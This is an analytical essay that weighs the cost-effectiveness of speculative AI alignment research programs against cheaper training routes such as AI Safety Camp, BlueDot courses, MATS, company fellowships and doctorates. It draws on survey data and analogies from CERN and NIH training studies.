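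An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning first has to work out which parts of training correspond to which parts of evolution. Most of the projects that managed this had fellows who already knew some machine learning, and PIBBSS admitted that it had not taught the others enough. Expertise in one science therefore seems to have carried over easily to agent foundations and poorly to work on current AI systems. The sample is small, but this is one of the few direct observations of transfer in alignment research, and it matches what psychologists would expect. A theorist moving from agent foundations to language models would presumably meet the same obstacle.

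PIBBSS also concluded that focusing on research was a healthy way to change people's careers as a side effect. People who defend speculative programs because they train researchers make the same argument on a larger scale. The argument may be right, since an able scientist will probably learn more from working on a real problem than from taking a course. But all 20 fellows did research, so PIBBSS had no comparison group.

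The third cohort of the PIBBSS fellowship, in 2024, was more senior, and PIBBSS said this led to more sophisticated and complete research. It also said that several early- and mid-career researchers had moved into AI safety. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", or mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside neural networks. That would be a respectable result for someone new to the field, though it is one mentor's opinion of one paper. If the work improved because the fellows were more experienced, the improvement is a selection effect.

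The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. Its 2026 fellowship was to run in London from June to September, with $4,000 a month and help with housing. In its call for applicants, the organisation said that past fellows had gone on to AI safety labs, the UK AI Security Institute, universities and independent research. Advertisements usually mention good outcomes, and the organisation gave no numbers, so readers can't tell whether most former fellows took these paths or only a handful did.

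Christopher Clay, who was not reporting on his own program, reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including PIBBSS and MATS. Over 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which did not seem very efficient to him. The eventual share is probably higher, because his figure includes current participants, who have not had the chance to do another. A second fellowship may be a sensible step for someone changing fields, but these repeats mean that a career change often takes more than one program, and that two programs can each count the same person as a success.

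### A month of looking for the right question

In 2026 AFFINE held its first seminar, a month-long retreat for thirty people, most with a technical or scientific background. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors, and so was Linsefors, four years after Refine. The organisers discouraged experiments and anything else that people could finish in a month. They wanted participants to think about the whole alignment problem and look for better ways to frame it.

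AFFINE argued that this is the most useful skill to train now, for two reasons. First, nobody can yet state the core problems of alignment satisfactorily, because concepts such as mind and value aren't good enough. Second, funders and most training programs reward work that others can quickly recognise as work. Newcomers can produce that in a few months only by accepting somebody else's framing, so people who might have done foundational research end up working on easier, related problems.

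AFFINE also argues that AI models improve fastest at tasks with a clear specification and an easily checked answer, such as programming and technical mathematics. It expects them to lag at deciding what the problem is. If people hand alignment research over to these models, somebody will still have to choose the questions and recognise bad answers, and people find it hard to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves. The scarce researchers would then be those who understand the problem well enough to pose it.

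Much of this is plausible, and it fits what employers told MATS about research taste. But the argument is about which skill will be scarce, and AFFINE offered little evidence on whether anyone can teach that skill in a month. It said that the best measure of its success would be how freely participants came to think, and that it believed it had succeeded but could not measure this. It pointed instead to the number of whiteboards people filled, which doesn't show whether they were framing the problem well.

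The organisers reported that they initially told participants nobody would judge them on output. The participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers solved the problem by telling them plainly that they were there to do ambitious theory. Participants this keen to please may also give generous ratings when the same organisers survey them.

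AFFINE relied on participants to teach each other. It built an app where they could list topics they were willing to explain, and found that most learning happened this way. The method saves mentors' time, but it makes the teaching depend heavily on who attends. Even if a month-long seminar is excellent for thirty able and curious people, repeating it with a weaker group might produce a much worse result.

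A month after the seminar, participants rated their willingness to recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. Their average ratings were 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity, and 8.1 for its effect on their mental state. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. AFFINE did not publish the number of respondents, so these averages may come from all thirty participants or from a much smaller group.

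AFFINE reports that several participants in its theory seminar worked, or wanted to work, in governance or public communication. The organisers at first saw their presence as a flaw, but these participants later said the seminar had been much more useful to them than governance events they had attended before or since. The organisers think this is because people who understand why alignment is hard will not change their minds about the danger after every minor technical advance. AFFINE now plans to admit people interested in governance and public communication deliberately.

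This supports the idea that knowledge of the alignment problem is useful outside theory. However, AFFINE did not say how many people were in the group, and "since" covers only about a month. The other events may have been much shorter, and people can learn more in a month than in a weekend, whatever the subject. Governance staff who choose to spend a month on alignment theory are also the ones most likely to enjoy it. They got this benefit from a single month, so their experience is poor evidence for paying anyone to do theory for years.

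### Why good ratings say little about careers

A month after a program, hardly anyone has had time to find a new job, let alone do useful work in it, so a participant who rates the long-term effect on productivity at 8 is making a forecast. That participant has also just spent a month with interesting people in pleasant surroundings, playing volleyball before dinner. Much of that would raise a rating without making anyone better at research.

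Missing answers can matter a lot when the group is small. Suppose 15 of AFFINE's thirty participants replied and rated it 9.1 on average, and the other 15 would have rated it 5. The average across all thirty would then be about 7. Nothing suggests this happened, but nobody can rule it out without a response rate.

In a survey, all five Refine participants said the program had been better than their alternatives, though this was partly a guess, since none of them had tried those alternatives. Shimi, the organiser, thought none of them had reached the program's goal. Both judgments could be right, because they were about different things. But a funder could have thought Refine a complete success or a complete failure, depending on whether they saw only the survey or only Shimi's score. They could not have predicted from either result that Bricman would be designing evaluations a year later.

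People's plans change too, even during much longer training. Vanderbilt University's *Biomedical Ph.D. alumni career goals and outcomes revealed in new research* (2023) describes a study that compared the career goals of 1,500 doctoral students with what they were doing one, three, five and ten years after graduation. McGill's *From goal to outcome* reports that 54% of students changed their career goal between entering the program and defending their thesis. If more than half of a group can change their goals over several years of training, what someone intends a month after a seminar is a poor guide to what they will be doing in five years.

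Checks like these would take little work for programs as small as Refine or AFFINE, which could follow every participant with a few emails a year. The programs would still need a comparison group. In 2024, an American fellowship in cancer prevention surveyed 189 of its alumni and 52 well-qualified applicants who had not joined, some of whom had applied decades earlier. Even this comparison is imperfect, because people who turn down a fellowship may differ from those who accept.

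## Whether the same people could have been trained better or more cheaply elsewhere

Someone who spends three years in a speculative program could instead have done a doctorate, a company fellowship, or a few months of mentoring followed by a job. A funder who wants trained researchers needs to know what those routes cost and how often they produce an additional researcher. Many programs publish something about their alumni, and some publish their costs, but few have tried to work out which alumni would have entered the field without the program.

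### AI Safety Camp

One of the few serious attempts to answer this question concerns AI Safety Camp, a part-time program that Linda Linsefors helps to run. Participants work in small teams on a project under a research lead and write up the result. The camp's organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. Two of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp, and they and the organisers could comment on the draft. Arb disclosed all of this and said that Sam Holton, who led the work, had investigated independently.

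Arb examined 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were online and long enough ago for later publications to have appeared. Of these, 21 had published safety research for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Arb then removed anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have ended up in safety research anyway. That left eight people whom the camp had plausibly brought into the field, and Arb estimated the rate at 5% to 10%.

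If a camp for 100 people costs $60,000 and ten of them become additional researchers, each additional researcher costs $6,000. If it costs $300,000 and only five do, each costs $60,000. Arb's two central estimates are $12,000, which combines the low cost with the low rate, and $30,000, which combines the high cost with the high rate.

The count of eight is the weak point, because Arb picked these people by reading career histories, with no comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have reached the same careers a year later by themselves. But the method also misses anyone who took a useful job and published nothing.

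Arb also surveyed participants, and 24 of 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate is only 1.6%, and the same division gives $37,500 to $187,500 per additional researcher. Leech was among those who called the camp pivotal, and Arb presented him as typical of the researchers the camp produces, an uncomfortable choice because he co-founded Arb. The most successful of these researchers seems to be Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of the 2026 interpretability paper that Linsefors worked on.

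Arb did not think the camp had taught people much. It thought a few weeks was too short to have a lasting effect on anyone's productivity, so it counted new researchers instead. One former participant said the camp had mainly given him the social encouragement to try. The camp is therefore cheap mostly because it recruits people and others pay to train them.

### An introductory course

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, followed up a whole cohort of 342 students. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports a cost of about £440 per student. Of the 342, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were doing so more or less full-time two years later.

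The whole increase of 105 can't be attributed to the course, because 85 of those people had already said on their application forms that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot Impact believes most of them would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course. The course cost about £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 per additional researcher if all 20 count and £15,000 if only half do.

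BlueDot was judging its own course, but unlike most programs, it had a record of what each person planned before the course began. It could also have checked what happened to the roughly 108 of its 450 applicants who received no offer, since it had asked them the same questions. If a similar share of them now work on AI safety, the course changed less than it appears to have. The case for the course is better if hardly any do, though BlueDot presumably made its offers to the more promising applicants.

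### What MATS alumni report

MATS gives people much more than a course does, including a mentor, an office and about three months of full-time research. Before the summer 2025 program, Kidd estimated that one more scholar would cost $35,000. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, as well as housing, meals and travel.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, so about 157 people must have been eligible. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. The share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

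Looking people up online avoids the problem of missing replies. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this for early recipients of the fund's grants, using public information because contacting people would have cost much more. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. He roughly estimates that 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. He produced the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of safety work. His sample also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do.

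Still, the 80% is about the same as MATS's own figure, even though the nine fellowships teach very different things and some mainly place people in jobs. If alumni of such different programs stay in the field at similar rates, a likely reason is that they were already committed to it when they applied. Clay could not say how many would have entered the field without a fellowship, and several people who run fellowships told him they badly want to know.

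In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That figure includes people who answered only "possibly", which is a weak claim. Fewer reported narrower benefits, with 24% saying MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month and 8% saying it had made one much better. Some alumni thought they had lost something by attending. A former machine-learning engineer said they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another respondent said they would probably have spent more time learning to code.

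Among alumni who had got past the first round of a job application, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could easily judge. A second survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents, but its published analysis contradicts itself about which benefits alumni named most often. In the table, 32 alumni credited MATS with better research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. But according to the text under the table, contacts and résumés "dominate the list", and alumni named skill less often.

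The text's ranking is right only if it counts résumés, contacts and references together, which have 75 mentions against 32 for skill, and one person may account for several of those mentions. It is wrong as a ranking of single benefits. Skill also ranked ahead of credentials in the 2024 answers, so the table is probably the better guide. The analysis is unsigned and belongs to a collection, MATS (2026), based on the program's internal records. A note in it about saving a problem to "project memory" suggests that an AI system did part of the work. According to the collection, the alumni who answered were the more engaged and successful ones, yet only about a quarter of them named skill.

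The same records could support a much better test, which would compare people who just got in with people on the waiting list. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, the information MATS had about applicants explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of them, and a coding test used in selection did not predict the ratings at all. These results are weak partly because everyone with a rating had already been selected, which leaves less variation to explain. Still, MATS can't tell very well who will do best near the cutoff, so the people on the waiting list should resemble those who just got in. If both groups are doing safety work at the same rate in 2028, MATS mainly selects people who would have done that work anyway.

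MATS's organisers see the program as speeding up careers more than converting people to safety research. They think most of its scholars would otherwise apply for a grant, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails, and they would not regard that as a failure of the program. A count of additional researchers leaves out the benefit of saving someone a year of this effort.

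### Company fellowships

AI companies now train safety researchers at their own expense. More than 200 people have done Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Each fellow spends four months on an experimental question proposed by a mentor at the company. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship, and more than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. The company doesn't require a doctorate or experience in machine learning, and it has taken people from physics and mathematics, so a mathematician who might once have gone to MIRI could apply.

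Anthropic fellows receive a stipend of $3,850 a week, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago notice for its graduate students. With about $15,000 a month for computing, four months cost roughly $127,000 per fellow, before mentors' time and office space. Since 35% of fellows join the company, that is about $360,000 per hire. Many of those hired might have got a job there anyway, since the fellowship also works as a four-month trial. But charitable funders pay none of this, and their money is better spent on people whom companies would not train, such as future government staff or researchers who want to be independent of the companies.

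### Supervised doctorates

Arb put the cost of supporting an American graduate student at roughly $60,000 a year. At that rate, three years of a theorist's time at $200,000 a year would pay for two five-year doctorates. A doctoral student also has a supervisor, which matters because Open Philanthropy's advisers compared MIRI's output with that of an unsupervised graduate student.

Universities have drawbacks as places to train alignment researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on them. A five-year doctorate is also long compared with how quickly AI changes. Someone who began one in 2021 to study language models would have started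 before ChatGPT existed.

But short programs inside the safety community can leave researchers ignorant of existing work, a weakness that a doctorate tends to correct. According to Transformer, some researchers in language technology are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods because they don't engage enough with mainstream academic work. Open Philanthropy's reviewers made a similar complaint about MIRI's mathematicians in 2016. Training people in a small and separate community thus carries this risk whether they prove theorems or run experiments.

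Students can also think about the whole alignment problem while doing a doctorate. In 2018, while it was funding MIRI, Open Philanthropy began supporting a small group of doctoral students in AI. It gave them a broad mandate to consider which research would be most valuable, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year. That is much of what people say a speculative program offers, and these students also had supervisors and were learning machine learning.

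### MIRI's retraining stipends

MIRI's own retraining program is the cheapest alternative that can be compared directly with a job at MIRI. Open Philanthropy funded the program's stipends with a discretionary grant of $150,000, with no published target for the number of people it should help. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) dates the grant to June 2018. The program took no formal applications (MIRI, 2018). Buck Shlegeris, a newly hired researcher, chose the candidates from people he met while recruiting for MIRI.

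At the last public count, three people had received stipends and two had finished. Both had reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist and hoped to work on safety later.

We can learn almost nothing about the success rate from one success out of two. Shlegeris was also looking for people who were already mostly sure they wanted to work on safety, so the stipends probably sped up careers more than they changed them. The choice of exercise is better evidence, because MIRI knew better than anyone what agent foundations could teach, yet the people it paid to prepare for work in the wider field practised machine learning. That may be partly because MIRI was hiring engineers for its own projects at the time.

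### The quality-adjusted research year

Counting researchers gives a beginner with one publication the same weight as an experienced research lead, though their work is not equally valuable. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, built a model to measure both on one scale. Its unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with specially designed inputs).

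For one participant in a program, the model calculates

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt,

where t runs from 0 to 60 years from now. The constant s depends on the person's job: a scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1. The constant a is ability. Inside the integral, h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is a discount for work done later, and k is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a program is this total with the program minus the total without it.

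*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives a simple example before any discounting. A program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. That makes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs each and 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million. With CAIS's fuller assumptions, the results are:

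| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship (for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

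Most of the inputs are what CAIS calls first-pass guesses, made by its staff and by people who run such programs. CAIS ran two of the four student programs itself, the undergraduate stipends and the summer course. They ranked first and third, so it wasn't simply favoring its own programs. Still, the stipends score about 70 times as high as Atlas, mainly because Atlas spent so much per student. A program's cost can evidently matter more than how much its participants enjoyed it or learned from it.

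The model also treats research a year from now as worth 20% less than research today, because CAIS assumes that early work in a new area has more influence on where the area goes. At that rate, a year of work that starts three years late is worth 0.8³, or about half, as much. If a future evaluator spends three years on theorems first, their evaluations are therefore worth about half as much in the model, unless the theorems make them about twice as good at evaluation. Some people think that safety research will be more useful later, when there are more advanced models to study. On that view, the delay reduces the value of the work much less.

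A researcher who worked on Arb's study tried to estimate AI Safety Camp's output on the same scale and got about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He expected the real figure to be lower because new researchers take time to get started. Even so, the camp would probably produce more research per dollar than the summer course, and perhaps about as much as the doctoral student.

### A worked example

No speculative program has published the figures for a similar calculation, so this example uses invented numbers. Ten researchers work on agent foundations for three years at $200,000 each per year, including overheads, for a total of $6 million. That annual cost is less than Open Philanthropy expected an extra researcher at MIRI to cost in 2016. Four of the researchers then move to useful work in interpretability, evaluations or governance, but two of them would have done so anyway. If the research itself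 is worth nothing, the program has spent $3 million for each of the two additional researchers, 50 times Arb's highest figure for AI Safety Camp.

The program is expensive even under generous assumptions. If none of the four who moved would have done so otherwise, each would cost $1.5 million. If all ten had moved, and only because of the program, each would cost $600,000, still ten times Arb's highest figure. The cost is high because the program pays full salaries for years.

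Another way to compare is to ask how poor the other routes would have to be before they cost $3 million per additional researcher.

| Route | Cost per person | Share who must be additional to match $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $600 to $3,000 | 0.1% or less |
| MATS | $35,000 | 1.2% |
| Anthropic fellowship | About $127,000 | 4.2% |
| Five-year doctorate | $250,000 to $300,000 | 8% to 10% |
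| Three years of agent foundations (invented) | $600,000 | 20% |

MATS would have to add only one researcher for every 86 scholars to do as well as the invented program. Nobody knows the actual rate, but it is hard to believe it is that low. If MATS adds one researcher for every ten scholars, it pays $350,000 for each. The $35,000 per scholar is the cost of one extra place and may not cover a fair share of the fixed costs, but doubling it would not change the conclusion.

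### What could close the gap

A defender's best answer is probably seniority. Arb counted people who had recently published for the first time, and safety organisations are short of people who can lead research. Suppose a funder takes one of Arb's most expensive recruits, at $60,000, and pays for five more years of work at $80,000 a year, Arb's estimate of what the Long-Term Future Fund pays to support a safety researcher. The total is $460,000 per recruit. If only one recruit in three becomes a research lead, each lead costs about $1.4 million, which reduces the cost gap from 50 times to about two times.

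That calculation favors the speculative program. It gives no value to the recruits' work in those five years, or to the whole careers of the two in three who never become leads. It also assumes that three years of agent foundations turns someone into a research lead in another subject, though former theorists who move to evaluations may have to start in more junior roles. Still, the $3 million and $60,000 figures can't be compared without allowing for experience, because the first is for a senior researcher and the second is for a beginner.

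Influence could matter even more. A single alumnus who founds an important organisation or changes a government's policy might be worth dozens of ordinary researchers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also describes a multiplier effect, in which time spent persuading an equally talented friend to make a career in the field may achieve more than the same time spent on one's own research. But to close a 50-fold gap, speculative programs would have to produce influential people far more often than cheap programs do. CAIS's model counts a professor as ten scientists. Even if both additional researchers in the example were given that weight and Arb's recruits were counted as ordinary scientists, the gap would still be fivefold.

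Cheap programs have influential alumni too. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Apollo may have needed both programs, but a funder who added up the successes each program reports would count it twice. A speculative program that had employed one of the founders could also have claimed credit for Apollo.

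The example assumed that the research was worthless, which no supporter of agent foundations believes. But for the training to cost no more than Arb's highest figure, the research would have to be worth at least $5.88 million, or 98% of the $6 million spent. If it were worth that much, the funder would be paying for research, and the training would have almost no effect on the decision.

The program's score in CAIS's unit depends heavily on that judgement. This estimate assumes that each of the ten theorists has the same ability as the talented scientist in the table and would otherwise do irrelevant work. If agent foundations is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the program produces about 205 QARYs in three years, or 34 per $1 million, which is level with the doctoral student. If it is ten times as relevant, as CAIS rates some topics, the program produces about 340 per $1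 million and ties with the undergraduate stipends for the highest score. If it is irrelevant, the program scores zero, and only the later careers of its alumni could justify the $6 million.

All these comparisons assume that the field can use another researcher. Arb pointed out that if money is scarcer than people, training more people won't advance the field, because each new grant recipient displaces another. This problem applies to cheap programs at least as much as to expensive ones. A funder who already has more good applicants than money may do better to pay an experienced researcher than to train a new one.

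### When there were fewer routes

None of the alternatives in the table existed when Soares attended his first MIRI workshop in 2013. MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22, and Anthropic's fellowship dates from 2025. A university was hardly an alternative either, because few professors would have supervised work on alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently.

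An able mathematician who cared about AI risk in 2014 could work at MIRI, find one of the few sympathetic academics, or do something else and wait. Three years at MIRI may have kept some people in the field who would otherwise have drifted away. For them, the hypothetical program's $3 million looks less extravagant when compared with the options available then. It is still a lot of money, and a funder in 2014 could have paid for a cheap mentoring program if anyone had thought of running one.

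By 2018, aspiring researchers had more places to train. That year MIRI and CFAR received more than 170 applications for 30 places on their summer program, up from 50 for 20 places the year before, and MIRI called the applicants extremely strong. AI Safety Camp also ran in 2018 and admitted about 80% of applicants, so many of the people MIRI turned away could probably have had a place there. In early 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund began paying people to learn new skills, with grants as small as $10,000.

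The field has since grown a great deal. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, at some 70 organisations. A beginner can now learn the arguments from a course, test their interest at a camp and find a mentor through a fellowship, without anyone paying them a salary for three years. Those who prefer theory can do this too. MATS has a theory track, and one of its early alumni later worked with MIRI's agent foundations team.

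These routes have become harder to get into, however. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Speculative programs may therefore give a place to good people whom MATS has no room for. But the $6 million in the example would pay for about 170 more places at MATS's price, if there were enough good mentors. MATS accepted only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors for its winter 2026 program, so more people were willing to mentor, though it may have thought that few of them were good enough.

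## What is known about training as a benefit of basic science

Supporters of basic science, which seeks understanding without a practical use in view, have long argued that it also trains people. Economists have tried to measure that benefit in fields that have trained far more people than AI alignment has. *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Salter and Martin, 2001) reviewed their econometric studies, surveys and case studies, and listed skilled graduates among the benefits. The econometric studies suggested that the total benefits were very substantial, but their methods had limits, and a large total return doesn't show how much came from training.

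According to Times Higher Education, researchers at Britain's Science Policy Research Unit said that one of the major ways basic research produces benefits is through skilled graduates who enter industry. Defenders of speculative alignment programs also expect the benefit to come from what people do after they leave.

### What a collider's trainees are worth

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory, built to study the basic forces of nature. Nobody can yet predict any economic use for its discoveries. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) examines whether it was worth its cost anyway. The paper estimates that about 36,800 students and postdoctoral researchers would train there between 1993 and 2025, and values the training at the extra pay they would earn because of it.

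The economists surveyed current and former trainees to estimate the extra pay. Those who already had jobs put it at 9.3% on average. The economists raised this by about 2.5 percentage points, to 11.8%, because some trainees had left research for better-paid work. They applied that figure to typical American salaries over a 40-year career and discounted later earnings by 3% a year.

On this reckoning the training is worth €5.5 billion, a third of the collider's total benefits of €16.4 billion. The collider cost €13.5 billion, so the net gain is €2.9 billion, and without the training there would be a loss of €2.6 billion. If the value of training rises and falls in proportion to the pay premium, the collider breaks even at a premium of

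11.8% × 2.6 / 5.5 ≈ 5.6%.

The collider, which cost billions, therefore passes or fails a cost-benefit test depending on whether former students earn 5% or 6% more than they otherwise would. Training alone could not have justified the collider, even if former students earned 11.8% more, because the project cost about €367,000 per trainee and each trainee gains about €150,000.

The share of one third also depends on what the economists left out. They set the value of any future use of the discoveries at zero, because nobody can estimate it, and valued the scientific papers at only €0.28 billion, about a twentieth of the value of the training. New knowledge is the collider's main purpose, and Herwig Schopper, who ran CERN from 1981 to 1988, argued in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) that a method that gives the papers less than 2% of the benefits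 can't really be measuring that knowledge. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the economists estimated B but left any practical payoff out of pV. Their result therefore doesn't show that training makes up a third of the value of an alignment program, whose supporters think success would be worth an enormous amount.

Schopper also pointed out that the economists assigned only 10% of CERN's general running costs to the collider. Assigning 75% would add several billion euros to the cost and could eliminate the surplus. He still thought the separate results, including those for education, were more useful than the total.

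### Where the pay figures come from

Florio and colleagues wanted to compare former trainees with similar people who had trained elsewhere, but they could not, because most of the trainees had arrived after 2008 and were still early in their careers. The 9.3% is therefore the trainees' own estimate. *A “LHC Premium” for Early Career Researchers?* (Camporesi, Catalano and colleagues, 2016) includes the full questionnaire. Trainees had to think of somebody CERN had not accepted and state how much more they earned, or would earn, than that person. Few people know what a rejected applicant earns. Even an accurate answer would reflect selection as well as training, since CERN presumably accepted the stronger candidates.

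Camporesi and colleagues derived a premium of 5% to 12% from 318 of the questionnaires. This doesn't confirm the 11.8%, because it measures the chance of expecting a salary in a given bracket, not the size of the salary. They calculated that each extra month at CERN added 0.27 percentage points to the chance that a person expected to end their career on more than €60,000 a year. The average stay was 44 months, and 44 × 0.27 is about 12, so the "12%" is a 12-point higher chance of expecting a salary in the top bracket. The 5% comes from the same calculation for the bracket below.

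Catalano, Giffoni and Morretta, in *Human and social capital accumulation within Research Infrastructures*, applied the same method to 438 people and got an estimate of 5% to 11%. The survey answers themselves are easier to interpret. About a third of respondents saw no difference between their pay and that of peers who had not been at CERN, 29% put the difference at up to 10%, and 37% put it higher. Only 15% of the people contacted replied.

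They also surveyed 322 team leaders, senior scientists who supervise students at CERN. Many team leaders also have students who never go there, so they are better placed to compare. 54% of them thought a premium of 5% to 12% was reasonable, and 31% expected a larger one. This gives the figure some support, but the team leaders saw it before giving their opinion, and people who send their students to CERN are likely to believe it does them good.

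Trainees who had stayed longer expected higher salaries, which Camporesi and colleagues took as a sign that CERN had taught them something and not just improved their résumés. It could also mean that the more able or more committed trainees stayed longer, and the same problem affects comparisons of long and short stays at MIRI. Of the trainees, 86% said they had gained technical skills, and contacts came near the bottom of their list, whereas team leaders put contacts first. If the team leaders are right, part of any salary premium comes from contacts rather than skill.

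### What people use after they leave

CERN's own study of careers, *Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience* (Bianchin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2019), received 2,692 replies to its main survey, 757 of them from people who had left particle physics. Most of those who had left worked in the private sector, and their most common jobs were software engineer and analyst. The skills from CERN that they most often called important in their new jobs were programming (465 people), working in an international group (459), data analysis (450) and logical thinking (389).

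Camporesi had reached a similar view in 2001, after surveying 671 students who worked on CERN's previous collider. He concluded that companies must want the students' skills, because they could not be interested in the students' knowledge of the laws of nature. According to Catalano and colleagues, those skills included working in large teams, handling large amounts of data and building sophisticated models.

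The economist Christian Zellner drew the same distinction for basic research in general. In *Evaluating the social economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (Zellner, 2002), he separates propositional knowledge, such as facts and theories, from the general problem-solving procedures that scientists use to produce it. He argues that studies of the benefits of science focus too much on the facts and theories, and that the procedures are useful to firms because they apply almost anywhere. His follow-up, *The economic effects of basic research* (Zellner, 2003), is about knowledge that reaches industry through scientists who move there.

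A defender of speculative research could welcome this, because it means the training can be useful even if the theory is not. Someone who never mentions the Löbian obstacle again might still use the habits they acquired while working on it. But those habits help only if the new job needs them. Collider trainees spent about half their time on tasks such as data analysis, and many then took jobs analysing data. Their new work was much closer to their old work than in the cases of far transfer that psychologists have looked for and mostly failed to find.

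CERN's theorists are a closer match for agent foundations researchers. Only four of the 169 who replied to a separate survey had left the field, compared with 28% of respondents to the main survey. Similarly, most of MIRI's 2016 agent foundations researchers who can be traced stayed in theory. The CERN survey isn't strong evidence that theorists are unable to leave, because only about 17% of those contacted replied, people who have left a field are harder to reach, and more than three-quarters of respondents had permanent or tenure-track jobs and so had little reason to go.

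Theoretical training doesn't seem to keep people from leaving the field, at least when they have also worked with data. In the main survey, 40% of the 252 respondents with some background in theoretical physics had left. Most of the 252 had worked on one of the experiments.

### Doctors who avoided Vietnam

The best evidence that research training can change careers comes from medicine. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could do their military service by spending two or three years as trainee researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Many who applied would otherwise have gone straight into treating patients. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) follows 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and reached the interview stage, comparing the 1,929 who attended with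 the 1,146 who did not. The comparison depends on the unsuccessful applicants' index cards, which an archivist found in 2015.

The men who attended had stronger academic records than those who did not. The researchers therefore estimated each man's chance of attending, e, from facts such as his medical school, his degrees and his early publications. They gave each attendee a weight of 1/e and each non-attendee a weight of 1/(1 − e). For example, if men with a certain record had an 80% chance of attending, each one who attended counts as 1.25 people and each one who did not counts as five. After weighting, the two groups have similar recorded backgrounds. The researchers also adjusted for people who left research early.

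Before adjusting for selection, attendees published about twice as many papers over their careers as non-attendees, 78 against 37. After adjustment, they published 68% more. They were also 17 percentage points more likely to start in a research job, down from 23 points before adjustment. Across the measures of output, adjustment reduced the apparent effect by 25% to 50%, even though everyone in the comparison had already passed a first screening. The remaining effect was still large, including among the roughly 60% of applicants who had published nothing before they applied, for whom it was just as large.

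If selection inflates the collider trainees' premium by as much, the true premium is between about 5.9% and 8.9%. At the lower end, almost all of the collider's surplus disappears. Pay and publications are different outcomes, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how much a missing comparison group could matter.

The NIH study also offers some evidence on whether people would have been trained as well elsewhere. Many of the men who did not attend got research training at other hospitals and universities, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. So the NIH seems to have offered something that most other places did not. Its effect on publications was smaller and less certain among later applicants. The researchers think this is probably because good training had become available elsewhere, though the quality of applicants may also have fallen. Alignment may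 have changed similarly since 2013, when MIRI had few competitors.

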